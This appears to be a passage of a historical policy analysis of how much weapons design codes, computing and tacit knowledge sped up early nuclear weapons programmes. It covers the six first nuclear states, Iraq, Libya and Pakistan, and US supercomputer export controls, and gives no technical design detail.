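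| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Mechanical calculators | Its own scientists' experience at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | Unclear | Some physicists had worked on fissile material in the wartime project |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | Unclear | Soviet reactor, plant designs and training, but little on weapon design |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | Unclear | Nuclear training abroad, and reports of Israeli help of uncertain kind |

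These starting dates are approximate. According to Dennis, President Roosevelt gave his first approval in October 1941. Counting from then, the American programme took nearly four years, about as long as the Soviet one. The Soviet Union also had a small wartime project, and including it would lengthen the Soviet total. A difference of one year between two programmes therefore means little. Chinese and South African scientists, however, seem to have taken much longer than the Americans, although they worked when computers were better.

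### MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument

The British and Soviet programmes are the more surprising cases, because both began by trying to copy a bomb that already worked. In a 1995 article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi contrast explicit knowledge, which people can put into words, symbols or computer files, with tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle. If explicit knowledge were enough to design a basic bomb, a state with fissile material and a detailed diagram should find it easy to make a copy. If tacit knowledge also matters, copying should be slow, and the copy may differ from the original.

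Their first evidence is that the Los Alamos physicists badly underestimated their task. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because the bomb would be easy once the plutonium existed. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who became its director, thought that about six theorists could probably solve the theoretical problems. Within three years of the first plans, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some were there because the project had moved plutonium purification to Los Alamos, but many were working on engineering problems the physicists had not foreseen.

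MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, including designers and the computing specialists who supported them, on unclassified matters only. By then an American design code typically had 100,000 to a million lines, and the designers had the fastest computers available. They still insisted that every code was an approximation. One said that the codes explained at best 95 per cent of the physical phenomena, and sometimes only half.

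The designers made up for limited computing with test results, and they considered a prediction "pretty good" if the actual yield came within 25 per cent of it. Even then they could not be sure why a code worked, because a test mostly measures the combined effect of everything in the explosion, and several models may fit the same result. One designer pointed out that a model could look right in one set of circumstances and be completely wrong in another, and that nobody would know which circumstances those were.

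Designers therefore needed the judgement, gained through experience, to know which parts of a code to believe. Senior designers passed it on by working beside junior ones and reviewing their proposals. One man tried to put it all into a classified textbook but failed because, he said, "It's too dynamic". The interviewees thought that a newcomer with a good background in physics took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. Their estimates of the number of good designers in the United States in the late 1980s ranged from about fifty to seventy.

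A foreign government that obtained an American code would get the program without the people who knew when to distrust it. Its own physicists could learn this, but they would need time and probably test results. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept, however, that such judgement may matter less for a large, basic weapon, which is what a state usually builds first. Their interviewees had mostly worked on compact, sophisticated weapons whose performance was very sensitive to small changes.

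### Why copying took so long

Their third body of evidence is the spread of the bomb. In 1945 Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the weapon about to be tested at Trinity. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, put aside his colleagues' own design because a copy seemed safer. Officials questioned his request for seventy people, but he eventually needed many times that number. Khariton later said that his staff "had to do all the same calculations and experiments". The engineering gave them the most trouble, and an experienced mechanical engineer had to be brought in as Khariton's deputy in 1948 to take charge of it.

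The British had a better start. More than twenty of their scientists had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs, whose memory of the work was outstanding. They had to leave their written records behind, and in 1946 Congress cut off further cooperation, so they wrote a working manual from memory. They could list the bomb's parts and explain how it worked, but none of them had done every job needed to make one. The first plans for an atomic research establishment, in 1944, provided for fewer than 400 staff, but by the start of 1952 the programme employed over 5,000 non-industrial staff, more than 1,000 of them on weapons. Penney's team also changed the American design because they were concerned about safety when crews assembled the weapon in flight, so the finished bomb was not an exact copy.

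A second American laboratory, Livermore, had even better access. Its staff could consult Los Alamos's diagrams and data and did not have to produce their own fissile material. Yet Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, both fizzled. Its designers had deliberately tried something different from Los Alamos, so the failures are weaker evidence than they first appear, but they do show that a well-funded team with the documents and the material could still fail. The first foreign tests all seem to have succeeded, and MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that this counts against a strong version of their view.

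Much of the British difficulty came from a lack of explicit rather than tacit knowledge. The team had to repeat experiments because the detailed numerical results were still at Los Alamos, and American secrecy kept them from a former ally. The repetition is one of the clearest signs in any of these programmes that withholding information created extra work. MacKenzie and Spinardi do not estimate how long the repetition took, or whether the bomb would have been ready sooner without it.

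### Uninventing the bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that governments could partly uninvent nuclear weapons. If nobody designed or made one for about two generations, the people with the skills would die without training successors. The physics, diagrams and programs would survive, but a government that wanted the bomb again would have to rediscover much of the craft. They compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction because it would slow rearmament, perhaps enough for intelligence agencies to notice in time.

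In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article marking fifty years since Hiroshima, Mackenzie and Spinardi called the belief that nobody can uninvent the bomb "largely wrong". They were more guarded in the academic version. A future government would know that a bomb was possible, which the Manhattan Project did not, and its engineers might pick up relevant skills from civil nuclear power or conventional explosives. It might also get by with a crude weapon and avoid the elaborate route that most programmes had followed. They thought that South Africa had to some extent taken such short cuts.

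Some disarmament scholars still hold this idea. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats disarmament as unmaking an entire system of materials, institutions and skills, and counts the erosion of tacit knowledge as part of that process.

### Replies to the argument

The most serious objection is that the later programmes also had fewer resources. The Soviet Union had to build an atomic industry in a country devastated by the war. Britain spent less on producing fissile material than the United States had, and other parts of the British government were reluctant to release skilled staff. French politicians disagreed over whether to have a bomb, and China started with far less industry than any of the others. Any of these differences could explain a few extra years, even if tacit knowledge played no part.

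MacKenzie and Spinardi concede most of this. Because every state in the table had to produce its own fissile material, they say they have "no way of knowing" how long the design work would have taken if the material had been ready at the start. They reject any conclusion of the form "it takes so many years to design a nuclear weapon". As in the critical-path example, the four years the Soviet Union took may simply be the time it needed to produce plutonium. If so, Khariton's team could have struggled with the copy for years without delaying the test.

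The British case is more informative. In the last year before the 1952 test, the team was still settling questions of design, casting and electrical equipment while worrying about the supply of plutonium. This suggests that neither the work on the weapon nor the plutonium supply had much time to spare, so a further delay in design might well have postponed the test. But the government had fixed the date in advance, and people working to a deadline often finish everything at the last minute, so the late work is only moderate evidence that design was holding up the programme.

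Another weakness of the interviews is that many weapons designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests in the early 1990s, and so had reason to say that computers could not replace their judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban agreed about tacit knowledge, as did the computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs as adequate. This reply is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the designers' testimony applies to simpler weapons.

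Tacit knowledge also does not always stay tacit. Dennis gives the example of a method of copying DNA that at first worked only when a gifted technician in each laboratory carried it out. Manufacturers later built the method into a machine that any laboratory can buy. Weapons design codes are partly similar, because their developers have written some of what they learned from decades of tests into files that others could copy. If so, the tacit knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi think makes bombs hard to copy is also a reason to protect codes. The more weapons design depends on experience, the more a code helps a state that has none, up to the point where its physicists would need that experience to use the code.

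### How a workforce learns

Dennis thinks a lack of tacit knowledge seldom stops a determined state, but makes its programme fail more often in the early stages, cost more and take longer. He calls this lack a "show slower" and thinks governments can use the extra time for diplomacy. However, his historical cases come largely from MacKenzie and Spinardi, so his agreement with them adds little independent support.

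*Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007), a *Physics Today* article, examines where nuclear weapons programmes get their skilled people. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its unemployed weapons scientists would move to states that wanted the bomb, and they paid for projects to keep them at home, but the exodus never happened. Carrigan found that successful programmes almost always rely on their own citizens and rarely recruit foreigners for important work. They send some of their scientists abroad for training, often in civil nuclear energy, and then bring them home to teach others.

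South Africa is her main example. Its atomic energy board sent students overseas in the early 1960s, and some worked in foreign nuclear facilities under an American programme for sharing peaceful technology. Five heads of South African laboratories trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and at least one of them later led the board. Most of the training was restricted to peaceful technology, but it helped produce people whom the government could later move to weapons work.

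This fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's finding that most bomb programmes had little contact with earlier weapons designers, because they could get the skills from reactors and research laboratories instead. It also means tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than their argument at first suggests. However, Carrigan studied only states that built weapons or made real progress towards them, and many countries have sent students to foreign nuclear laboratories without ever seeking a bomb. Her evidence shows how successful programmes found their staff, but not how much time the training saved.

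Engineers can also gain tacit knowledge through trial and error more quickly than the term suggests. Carrigan describes how Iranian engineers lost a number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to an assembly mistake that their written information had not prevented. They found the cause themselves, probably after some weeks. Hundreds of such problems could delay a programme by years, but only if its engineers had to solve them one after another.

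### Whether a code would have saved time

The six programmes show that a state could build a first fission weapon without a weapons design code. The United States certainly did, since it had no one to get a code from. The Soviet Union and Britain almost certainly did, and the other three very likely did. This result agrees with the Nth Country Experiment and is stronger in one respect, because five of the six states tested their designs and found out whether they worked.

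None of the six states is known to have had a design code, so the table cannot show whether one would have made any of their programmes quicker. Programmes with better computing were not faster, which suggests that other work usually determined how long they took. But the later states were also poorer, so a code might have helped them without a visible effect on the dates.

The hydrogen bomb is the one case in which a shortage of computing clearly held designers back. Fitzpatrick, in *Teller's Technical Nemeses*, shows that the Los Alamos scientists could not tell whether Teller's original design would work, because the calculation was too large. They ran a simplified version on ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, in 1945 and 1946 and learned very little. John von Neumann estimated that doing the whole calculation by hand would take a hundred people four years. In 1951 Teller and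 Stanislaw Ulam found a different design that was easier to calculate, and the Americans tested it the following year. Fitzpatrick lists the shortage of computing as an outstanding cause of the long delay, though not the only one, and contrasts the hydrogen bomb with the fission bomb, which took about three years.

For a first fission bomb, a tested design code would most likely have saved time on repeated calculation. Penney's team worked through a numerical simulation for its new design in 1950 and changed the design again in 1951. A tested code would have shortened that work and given the team more reason to trust its design, as it would have for the Nth Country designers. But a recipient might not have relied on the code without checking it. Khariton's staff had a description of a bomb that had worked in New Mexico and over Nagasaki, and they still repeated the calculations and experiments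 before they built their own.

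## Iraq, Libya and Pakistan

Iraq based its weapon design work on published science and documents its agents could photocopy, and it made almost no fissile material of its own. Libya bought weapon design documents from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, but was far from being able to make fissile material. Pakistan reportedly received a design from China while it was learning to enrich uranium.

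No evidence has emerged that Iraq, Libya or Pakistan had a foreign weapons design code. Their experience still helps in judging how useful one would have been, because a code helps its users produce a design. If a state gained little time from a finished design, it would probably have gained little from a code.

### How Iraq did its calculations

Iraq turned to secret uranium enrichment after Israel bombed its French-built reactor in June 1981. Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, dates the formal decision to build weapons to 1988, with a first weapon due by the summer of 1991. Albright took part in the inspections after the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council assigned the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to find and dismantle the programme.

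The inspectors found a far larger program than they had expected. Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimated that the program had employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and valued the staff and equipment at $5–10 billion over ten years. Dillon and Baute, in *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq*, put the funding at more than $3 billion, most of it for enrichment. Yet the IAEA found no sign that Iraq had produced more than a few grams of weapon-usable material, according to FAS's digest of the agency's reports, *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*.

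It is not clear who did the computing. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* lists computer modelling under the third of the program's four main groups. Dillon and Baute, who led the IAEA's Iraq team one after the other, describe that group as providing engineering services, administration and procurement. The two descriptions may be compatible, since running computers for the other three groups would count as a service.

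In November 1991 inspectors asked Iraqi officials about their calculations of the energy a bomb would release. According to the inspection report, IAEA (1991), the officials said they had used a program "obtained from the literature" and had varied several inputs for which they had no settled values, to see how much the result changed. By this account Iraq had little trouble finding a program. It lacked reliable input data and had no past tests to check the results against, so its program was not a weapons design code.

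The officials had reasons to play down the work. They had admitted to weapons research only a month earlier, and the inspectors called their answers about it vague and general. In 1995 they admitted more. The Wisconsin Project reports that Iraq had considered several designs and run the relevant codes on a Japanese computer at its main nuclear research centre. Nothing in the later admissions suggests that any of these codes came from a weapons laboratory.

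Iraq also needed computer programs for enrichment, because its main method used large magnets that its engineers had to design. Khidhir Hamza, a former senior official in the programme, described the search in interviews with the Institute for Science and International Security. Albright and O'Neill (1999), in *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Related Technologies*, report that Iraq found American magnet programs at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, and others in a program library in Belfast that charged a few thousand dollars a year. The only difficulty Hamza recalled was making CERN's programs run on a different make of computer. Iraqi scientists compared enrichment methods in 1981 and saw one advantage of this method as the absence of its software and main equipment from export control lists.

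A licence requirement on those magnet programs might have delayed Iraq more than secrecy about weapons codes did, since enrichment was the slower task. But the delay would probably have been short. The first enrichment plant was at least a year behind schedule by August 1990, and the troubles Hamza described there involved ion sources and electrical sparking. The Iraqis seem to have been good at magnets. Albright considers parts of their magnet design more advanced than the American wartime version.

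### What Hamza thought slowed the work

Hamza's account comes closest to an insider's list of what held up the Iraqi weapon designers, and it mentions codes only in connection with enrichment. Hamza complained more about not knowing which information to believe. Iraqi agents brought back much bogus material along with the useful reports, and he said that American disinformation in the 1980s had "confused us considerably". Albright and O'Neill conclude that lack of knowledge led to many false starts that delayed the programme.

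After Hamza's group found a wrong equation in a Manhattan Project textbook, its members suspected that other figures the Americans had published were wrong too, perhaps on purpose, and set up experiments to remeasure some of them. Many turned out to be correct. Secrecy can therefore slow a weapons programme even when the data it needs are public, because scientists who know that a government hides some facts may doubt the ones it releases. The data library of a real weapons code would have spared the group this work only if its members had trusted a stolen code more than a published book.

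Iraq's own secrecy also hindered its weapons programme. Hamza said that the programme could not hire foreign experts even for basic work on explosives, which has many civil uses, because their presence might have exposed it. He also said that Iraq could buy equipment easily but struggled to install and maintain it, and that "Iraqi technicians were not that good". The skills they lacked are the tacit knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind, and no design code would have supplied them.

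Iraqis could get many of the documents they wanted from foreign libraries. Unclassified American laboratory reports were often unavailable in developing countries, so in 1984 an Iraqi agent borrowed a student's card at the University of Wisconsin and copied about 300 of them. Two Iraqis attended an open conference on detonation in Oregon in 1989 and, according to Hamza, came home with answers to most of the questions troubling their colleagues.

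The institute that interviewed Hamza warned readers that his draft report was deficient in several ways and that the interview transcripts were inconsistent. For example, he played down the value of Manhattan Project documents in his report but made them sound extremely useful in the interviews. He also said an American handbook contained information that the institute could not find in what it took to be the same book. Albright and O'Neill say he did not respond when they raised the problems. A technical reviewer thought he had left out many ways Iraq could have acquired information.

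Hamza made at least one other claim that now looks doubtful. According to the Wisconsin Project, he said Iraq perfected a part for another enrichment method in 1993, while inspectors were in the country. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) recorded no evidence that Iraq had revived its programme. Hamza is more credible on the false starts, since he gained nothing by describing his own group's confusion. But he was talking to Americans who had paid for a study of how to protect information better, and he may have overstated how much information mattered.

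### The crash plan of 1990

Until August 1990 Iraq's weapon designers had time to spare. By their own account they were about a year behind the 1991 target and expected to finish in 1992. Estimates of when enriched uranium would have been ready are later. A British briefing quoted in the Iraq Inquiry's chapter *Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002* gives late 1993 for a crude device, had there been no war, and Albright's projection gives 1995 for the first bomb's worth of uranium. Davis and Kay, however, thought Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material. The shorter estimate would have left the designers almost no spare time.

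After Iraq invaded Kuwait, its leaders decided to use highly enriched uranium already in the country, in the fuel of two research reactors, supplied by France and the Soviet Union. The IAEA inspected this uranium regularly. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the minister in charge, ordered a bomb within six months. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, the Iraqis intended to divert the fuel after the IAEA's routine inspection in November 1990. In the critical-path example, they were trying to move from the top row of the table to the bottom one.

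Engineers finished the plant for recovering the uranium just before the allied bombing campaign began on January 17, 1991. The bombing wrecked the plant before they had recovered any uranium. The IAEA later accounted for all the fuel and removed it from Iraq.

The inspectors concluded that Iraq could not have met the six-month deadline. Several of them thought Iraq could have finished a device by the end of 1991 and perhaps by the middle of the year. Albright calls this estimate highly uncertain because it assumes that Iraq would have solved its remaining problems. It still had to settle the design of two components and turn the uranium into metal parts. A warhead small enough for a missile would have taken significantly longer.

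Whether design delayed the bomb depends on what Iraq planned to do with the uranium. At the planned rate, recovering it from the fuel would have taken almost six months, until about July 1991. Albright notes that the engineers could have dissolved the fuel faster, but may not have needed to because the weapon work was running late. If so, the designers and the people making parts delayed the bomb by a few weeks to half a year.

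But the plan also called for further enriching part of the uranium in centrifuges that Iraq had not finished building. They were due to start in July 1991 and run for three to six months, a schedule Albright thought unlikely. Under this plan, the uranium would have been ready last. Hamza said that his colleagues also made calculations for a weapon that could use the fuel without further enrichment. Nobody outside Iraq knows which option the leadership would have chosen.

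Even if the weapon work was the slowest task, a code would have helped with only some of it. Dillon and Baute credit the explosives team's "somewhat empirical approach", meaning trial and error, with significant progress. Iraqi engineers also had to learn to cast and machine uranium by doing it. A tested code might have helped them find out sooner which components would work, but not how to make them.

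The record is also incomplete. The Wisconsin Project states that Iraq had a successful bomb design and lacked only fissile material. Dillon and Baute report that Iraq always denied having produced engineering drawings, and that inspectors assumed as a precaution that it knew how to make a weapon. In 1997 the IAEA asked Iraq for a written summary of how far its theoretical and practical work had gone, and Iraq refused (IAEA 1997). Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate wrote in *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997) that any such assessment would be "speculative and subjective". Iraq may have been hiding something, but the objection had some merit.

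Iraq may have had a chance to obtain a finished weapon design in late 1990. An intelligence memo from that October, which Iraq surrendered in 1995, described an intermediary who claimed to speak for Khan and offered a weapon design and help with enrichment for money. The Iraqis suspected a trap and asked for a sample, but the war began before they received one. The IAEA never established whether the offer was genuine. Iraq maintained that it had accepted no foreign help except with its centrifuges.

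### Libya's documents

Libya did buy from Khan's network, as Iran had. In December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi's government announced that it was giving up its nuclear programme, and handed over weapon design documents along with its centrifuges. Libya told the IAEA that it had received the documents in late 2001 or early 2002. Some of the text was in Chinese, and American officials concluded that China had earlier given the design to Pakistan. People who examined the papers reported that parts were missing.

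Libyan officials said that they had done nothing with the documents, had nobody competent to evaluate them, and would have had to ask the supplier for help if they had decided to build a weapon. They had an interest in sounding harmless, but the rest of the programme supports their account. Libya had ordered about 10,000 centrifuges but had run only small test groups of them, and it had no prospect of getting enough uranium for a bomb for years.

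Libya had owned a weapon design for about two years when it gave up its program, and the design had not brought it any closer to a bomb. It had not yet reached the stage where it could use one. If Gaddafi had continued and the centrifuges had worked, his government would eventually have had fissile material but no weapon designers, and the documents might then have saved it years.

### Pakistan's two accounts

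Pakistan had far more scientific and technical capacity than Libya. President Zulfikar Ali Bhutto gathered the country's scientists in January 1972, soon after its defeat by India, and asked them to build a bomb. Later that year the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission set up a small group of theoretical physicists under Riazuddin, a former student of the Nobel laureate Abdus Salam. Khan came home from the Netherlands a few years later with stolen centrifuge designs and built an enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad. By most accounts the plant began producing weapon-grade uranium in the first half of the 1980s.

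Veterans of the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission say they designed the bomb themselves. By their account, Riazuddin's group started from open literature, much of it American, and had a workable design by the end of the 1970s. In March 1983 their colleagues set off a complete device without its fissile core to test the rest of it. Pakistan did not explode a nuclear weapon until May 1998.

In letters that became public in 2009, Khan wrote that in the early 1980s China had given Pakistan drawings of a weapon and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. Pakistan's government rejected his account, and China has denied helping any country to build nuclear weapons. But a US State Department briefing paper of June 1983 concluded that China had helped Pakistan with fissile material and possibly with the design of a device.

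The commission and Khan's laboratory were bitter rivals, and each had reason to shape the story to claim the credit. Khan also wrote while he was under suspicion, or already detained, for selling nuclear secrets, and it suited him to show that his government had traded in them long before he did. Both accounts can be partly true, because the commission could have had its own design when the Chinese one arrived.

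If the veterans are right about their dates, the Chinese design did little to bring the first Pakistani weapon forward, because the physicists were ready before the uranium was. The same would have been true in Iraq without the crash plan. If Khan's version is right, the design could have had a larger effect. A gift of uranium would have given Pakistan the material at once and left design as the slower task, but the gift also included a design. China had already tested that design, and this assurance may have mattered more than the drawings to a government that did not test a weapon until 1998.

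### Whether a design caps the value of a code

A code helps a state build its first weapon only by helping it arrive at a design and trust it. A code should therefore save no more time than a finished design that the state can trust would. For these programmes, the time saved by such a design is easier to estimate.

| Programme | Source of design information | Fissile material | Time a finished design could have saved |
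|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq before August 1990 | Open literature and its own work | One to three years later than the design, on most estimates | Probably none |
| Iraq's crash plan | The same | In hand, as reactor fuel | Up to about half a year |
| Libya | Documents from Khan's network | None, with enrichment barely begun | None by 2003 |
| Pakistan | Its own work, and reportedly a Chinese design | Enrichment starting up, and reportedly a gift of Chinese uranium | Little if the commission is right, more if Khan is |

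On these figures, a code would have saved Iraq a few months at most. The half-year for the crash plan runs from July 1991, when the uranium would have been ready without further enrichment, to the end of the year, the later of the inspectors' two dates. That overstates what a code could have saved, because some of the time was needed to make parts.

The cap depends on the recipient, however. Libya's cap is zero because it lacked material and designers, so that figure can't be applied to a country that has both. The cap would be much higher for a government that had bought or stolen enough uranium and had no design work under way. The CIA thought in 2002 that Iraq was close to that position. In *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* it judged that Iraq could build a weapon within a year if it got the material from abroad, and otherwise probably not until the second half of the decade.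 The agency was wrong about what Iraq was doing, but most analysts shared its view that the date depended on the material.

The argument also assumes that the design suits the state that receives it. A design describes one device made from one kind of material, whereas a code lets its owner change the device and calculate the effect. Iraq needed to do this at least twice, once because its first design was too heavy for its missiles and the government ordered a lighter one. A foreign design might also have been too heavy, and the Iraqis could not have learned how to change it from drawings alone. This problem would have affected the date of a missile warhead more than that of a first device, which only had to explode.

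The second case was the reactor fuel. Iraqi scientists were trying to work out whether they could skip the extra enrichment, which was due to take at least three months and would probably have taken longer. They might have settled that question with a tested code, but not with a foreign design for more highly enriched uranium. On this point a code could have saved Iraq as much time as a finished design, or more, so the cap does not hold. The Iraqis did make the calculation with what they had, so a code would have given them more reason to trust the answer.

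The argument is weaker still because a state may not be able to trust a design it is given. Iraq feared that the design it was offered in 1990 was a trap, and Libya had nobody who could tell whether its documents were any good. A state can use a code to check a design, and can use a design that someone else has tested to check a code, so each is more useful with the other. The Chinese drawings, if Pakistan did receive them, would have been most useful to the physicists who had already spent a decade on their own design and could see where the two differed.

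## Supercomputer export controls and nuclear testing

The United States also tried to limit foreign weapons simulation by controlling exports of the computers that run it. Cray Research, an American company, began selling supercomputers, the fastest computers of their day, in the mid-1970s. Over the next two decades, American officials refused or restricted sales to India, Israel, Brazil, China and the Soviet Union, and later Russia. Supercomputers were easier to control than software. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, notes that early ones were large and few and needed prolonged support from the maker, which made them hard to acquire and use in secret.

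The controls are weak evidence on whether a shortage of computing slowed states seeking a first weapon, because most of the states they targeted already had the bomb. The Soviet Union and China had tested weapons before Cray sold its first machine, India exploded a device in 1974, and Israel, by most accounts, had built weapons by the late 1960s. Brazil was the exception, and its government gave up its military programme around 1990 for political reasons. The controls are better evidence on whether a shortage of computing slowed states that wanted lighter weapons or hydrogen bombs.

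### The Energy Department's figures

In January 1986 the Energy Department, which runs the American weapons laboratories, produced a report on why weapons designers needed supercomputers. Gary Milhollin, a law professor who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, used the department's figures to oppose supercomputer exports, first in The Washington Post (1990) and then in *Designing the Third World Bomb* (Wisconsin Academy Review, 1990).

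The department estimated that designers had needed about 180 physical tests, none involving a nuclear explosion, for the high-explosive part of a 1955-era weapon, and that modern computing had cut this to fewer than five. It also estimated that a team using 1940s calculators would need five years to do what a Cray did in one second. Its staff had run the Manhattan Project's design on a Cray and got the correct yield in twenty minutes, whereas nobody in the 1940s could determine the yield without a test.

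Supporters of the exports replied that the first bomb builders had no supercomputers, so a supercomputer could not be essential to building nuclear weapons. Milhollin conceded that lacking one "will not stop a country from making its first atomic bomb". But he argued that the early designers had made up for poor computing with tests, while a state with a supercomputer could design more efficient warheads with few tests. He thought this advantage was crucial for countries short of money and staff.

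The five-year figure shows how fast a Cray was, but not how much of that speed a bomb designer needs. Five years contain about 158 million seconds, so a team completing one operation a second would take five years to match one second of work by a machine that did 158 million operations a second. An American law of 1988 set the threshold for a supercomputer at almost exactly that speed. The scientists of 1945 managed with the calculations that people and punched-card machines could do in a few months.

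The twenty-minute calculation is weak evidence for a different reason. By the 1980s the department's scientists already knew the answer and had spent forty years adjusting their codes to match test results. A Brazilian physicist with the same Cray but no such code could not have repeated the calculation. The figure of 180 tests is more relevant to delay, since a poor country might save much time by skipping most of them. But it describes a weapon designed ten years after the first one, and the saving again came from the codes and the experience behind them as well as from the machine.

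### What India could not buy

India's shortage of computers began well before Cray's first foreign sales. Venkataraman (1996), a physicist who built computers for India's defence ministry, recalled in *Parallel Computers* that the United States was reluctant to sell India large machines, especially after the 1974 explosion. The result was a "severe computer drought" in which Indians wrote hardly any large programs, and he thought Indian programming had still not recovered. He also blamed a lack of foreign currency, pressure to buy Indian-made machines, and decision-makers who knew little about computers.

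In 1984 the United States and Japan, then the only suppliers, agreed not to sell supercomputers to developing countries that had rejected the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, as India had. India wanted a Cray to forecast the monsoon. A minister said in a written answer to parliament that the United States would release the XMP-14 but not the more powerful XMP-24 (Rajya Sabha, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A*, 1987). The weather service got the smaller machine under a security plan that limited it to a single program and one kind of data, so that an audit could easily detect any other use.

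The plan seems to have worked. In May 1992 the *Times of India* reported that scientists with urgent calculations for a combat aircraft and missiles had tried to use the weather service's Cray and been turned away. Stuart Auerbach described the episode in a March 1993 *Washington Post* article, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted sn1205 before delivery* (2021). The article was mainly about a second Cray, which the company built around 1990 for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. The Bush administration argued for two years about how to keep that machine from being used for weapons work, because many people at the institute would have used it for many purposes. India gave up waiting in December 1992, and by then no other customer wanted the machine.

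India had already started building its own supercomputers. UNIDO, the United Nations industrial development agency, attributes the country's 1987 national supercomputing mission partly to delays in getting a Cray for weather forecasting and partly to confidence in Indian talent. The Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, founded in 1988, built a machine called Param within three years. According to Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993), Param took 300 person-years of work and cost 370 million rupees, while an advanced Cray cost up to 300 million.

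Param's designers avoided the hardest engineering by linking many cheap processors. By 1993 the latest model was, on paper, 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy, and it cost $350,000, compared with $10 million for the Cray. That figure for power overstates Param's performance because, as Venkataraman pointed out, such machines are fast only on problems that programmers can split into parts. American export controls had also left a gap, since Param's processors were American.

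India's main nuclear research centre and a defence laboratory both built their own computers for strategic use because the United States had blocked the use of Cray supercomputers in nuclear and space research, according to Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray*. Venkataraman ran the defence laboratory's project, which began with a conversation in March 1987 about computing for the combat aircraft. By 1992 his team had a working 128-processor machine, but commercial chips had improved so quickly that the aircraft's designers already wanted something much faster.

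Once India decided to develop a substitute for the supercomputers it could not buy, it needed four or five years to do so. Its defence scientists had gone without for perhaps a decade before that decision. This is the closest thing in the record to a measured delay from limiting simulation, though the delay was in getting computers and not in building weapons.

Americans drew opposite conclusions from India's development of its own supercomputer, Param. Milhollin told Auerbach that India's having to build one "vindicates our policy", since a man's ability to make a pistol was no reason to sell him an assault rifle. Willard Workman of the US Chamber of Commerce called the episode a horror story for both trade and non-proliferation. Milhollin was right that denial made India spend money and skilled labour. But the United States also lost its say over how India used the computer. The American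 rules that had kept missile engineers away from India's weather-forecasting Cray did not apply to Param, which India could also sell to anyone.

*Between a Rock and a Hard-Drive* (Arquilla, 1996) compares supercomputer export controls with Britain's nineteenth-century restrictions on steam engine exports. Those restrictions raised French naval costs by over 35 per cent, but France built its own engine industry anyway.

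### Why the thresholds rose

American officials defined a supercomputer by its speed and repeatedly raised the threshold as computers got faster. The 1984 agreement with Japan set it at 100 million operations a second. By the early 1990s it was 195 million, measured in a slightly different unit, and in 1993 the Clinton administration raised it to 2 billion according to Johnston, or 1.5 billion according to government auditors. From January 1996, civilian buyers in Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel could get machines of up to 7 billion without a licence, while military and weapons-related buyers needed one for machines of 2 billion or more. Brazil was in a more favoured group with a limit of 10 billion.

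Advances in computing were one reason for the change. Desktop computers of the 1990s matched the supercomputers of the 1980s, so export limits meant for Crays began to cover office workstations. A trade association complained that buyers could turn such workstations into supercomputers by swapping parts, like "a Lego set". The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counts a cluster of ordinary personal computers as a high-performance machine, and customs controls cannot stop a country from wiring computers together.

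Another explanation for the relaxed controls was money. The Cold War had ended, and the computer industry lobbied hard during and after the 1992 election. Milhollin's *Fire Sale* (The New York Times, 1995) accused Defense Secretary William Perry, a former computer executive, of heeding Silicon Valley. Arquilla doubted that the industry had that much influence, because its firms and trade associations gave only $720,000 in the 1994 congressional elections, against $15.5 million from agriculture. Donations are a poor measure of influence, though, and Arquilla allowed that Clinton might have been courting California's voters.

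The administration formally justified its decision with a study by Stanford University researchers, who concluded that machines performing 4 to 5 billion operations a second were already uncontrollable and that those performing 7 billion soon would be. Congress asked its auditing agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to check. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report on how officials had made the decision, found that the Stanford study lacked evidence for this conclusion and had not considered how countries of concern might use the machines. A companion GAO report with the same main title, *Export Controls* (1998), found that American firms and their subsidiaries dominated the market and had lost no sales to foreign rivals in the countries of concern.

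When the administration raised the limits again, GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reported that auditors could not assess its justification. GAO called a later increase "analytically weak", according to IT World Canada.

The Commerce Department answered that counting foreign sellers was a Cold War habit that made little sense in a global market. The GAO had better evidence about 1998. It had found that the machines China, India and Russia built for themselves, often with American processors, were fewer, less powerful and of lower quality than American, Japanese and European ones. But Commerce better understood where computing was going, and the GAO agreed that rapid progress was making control harder.

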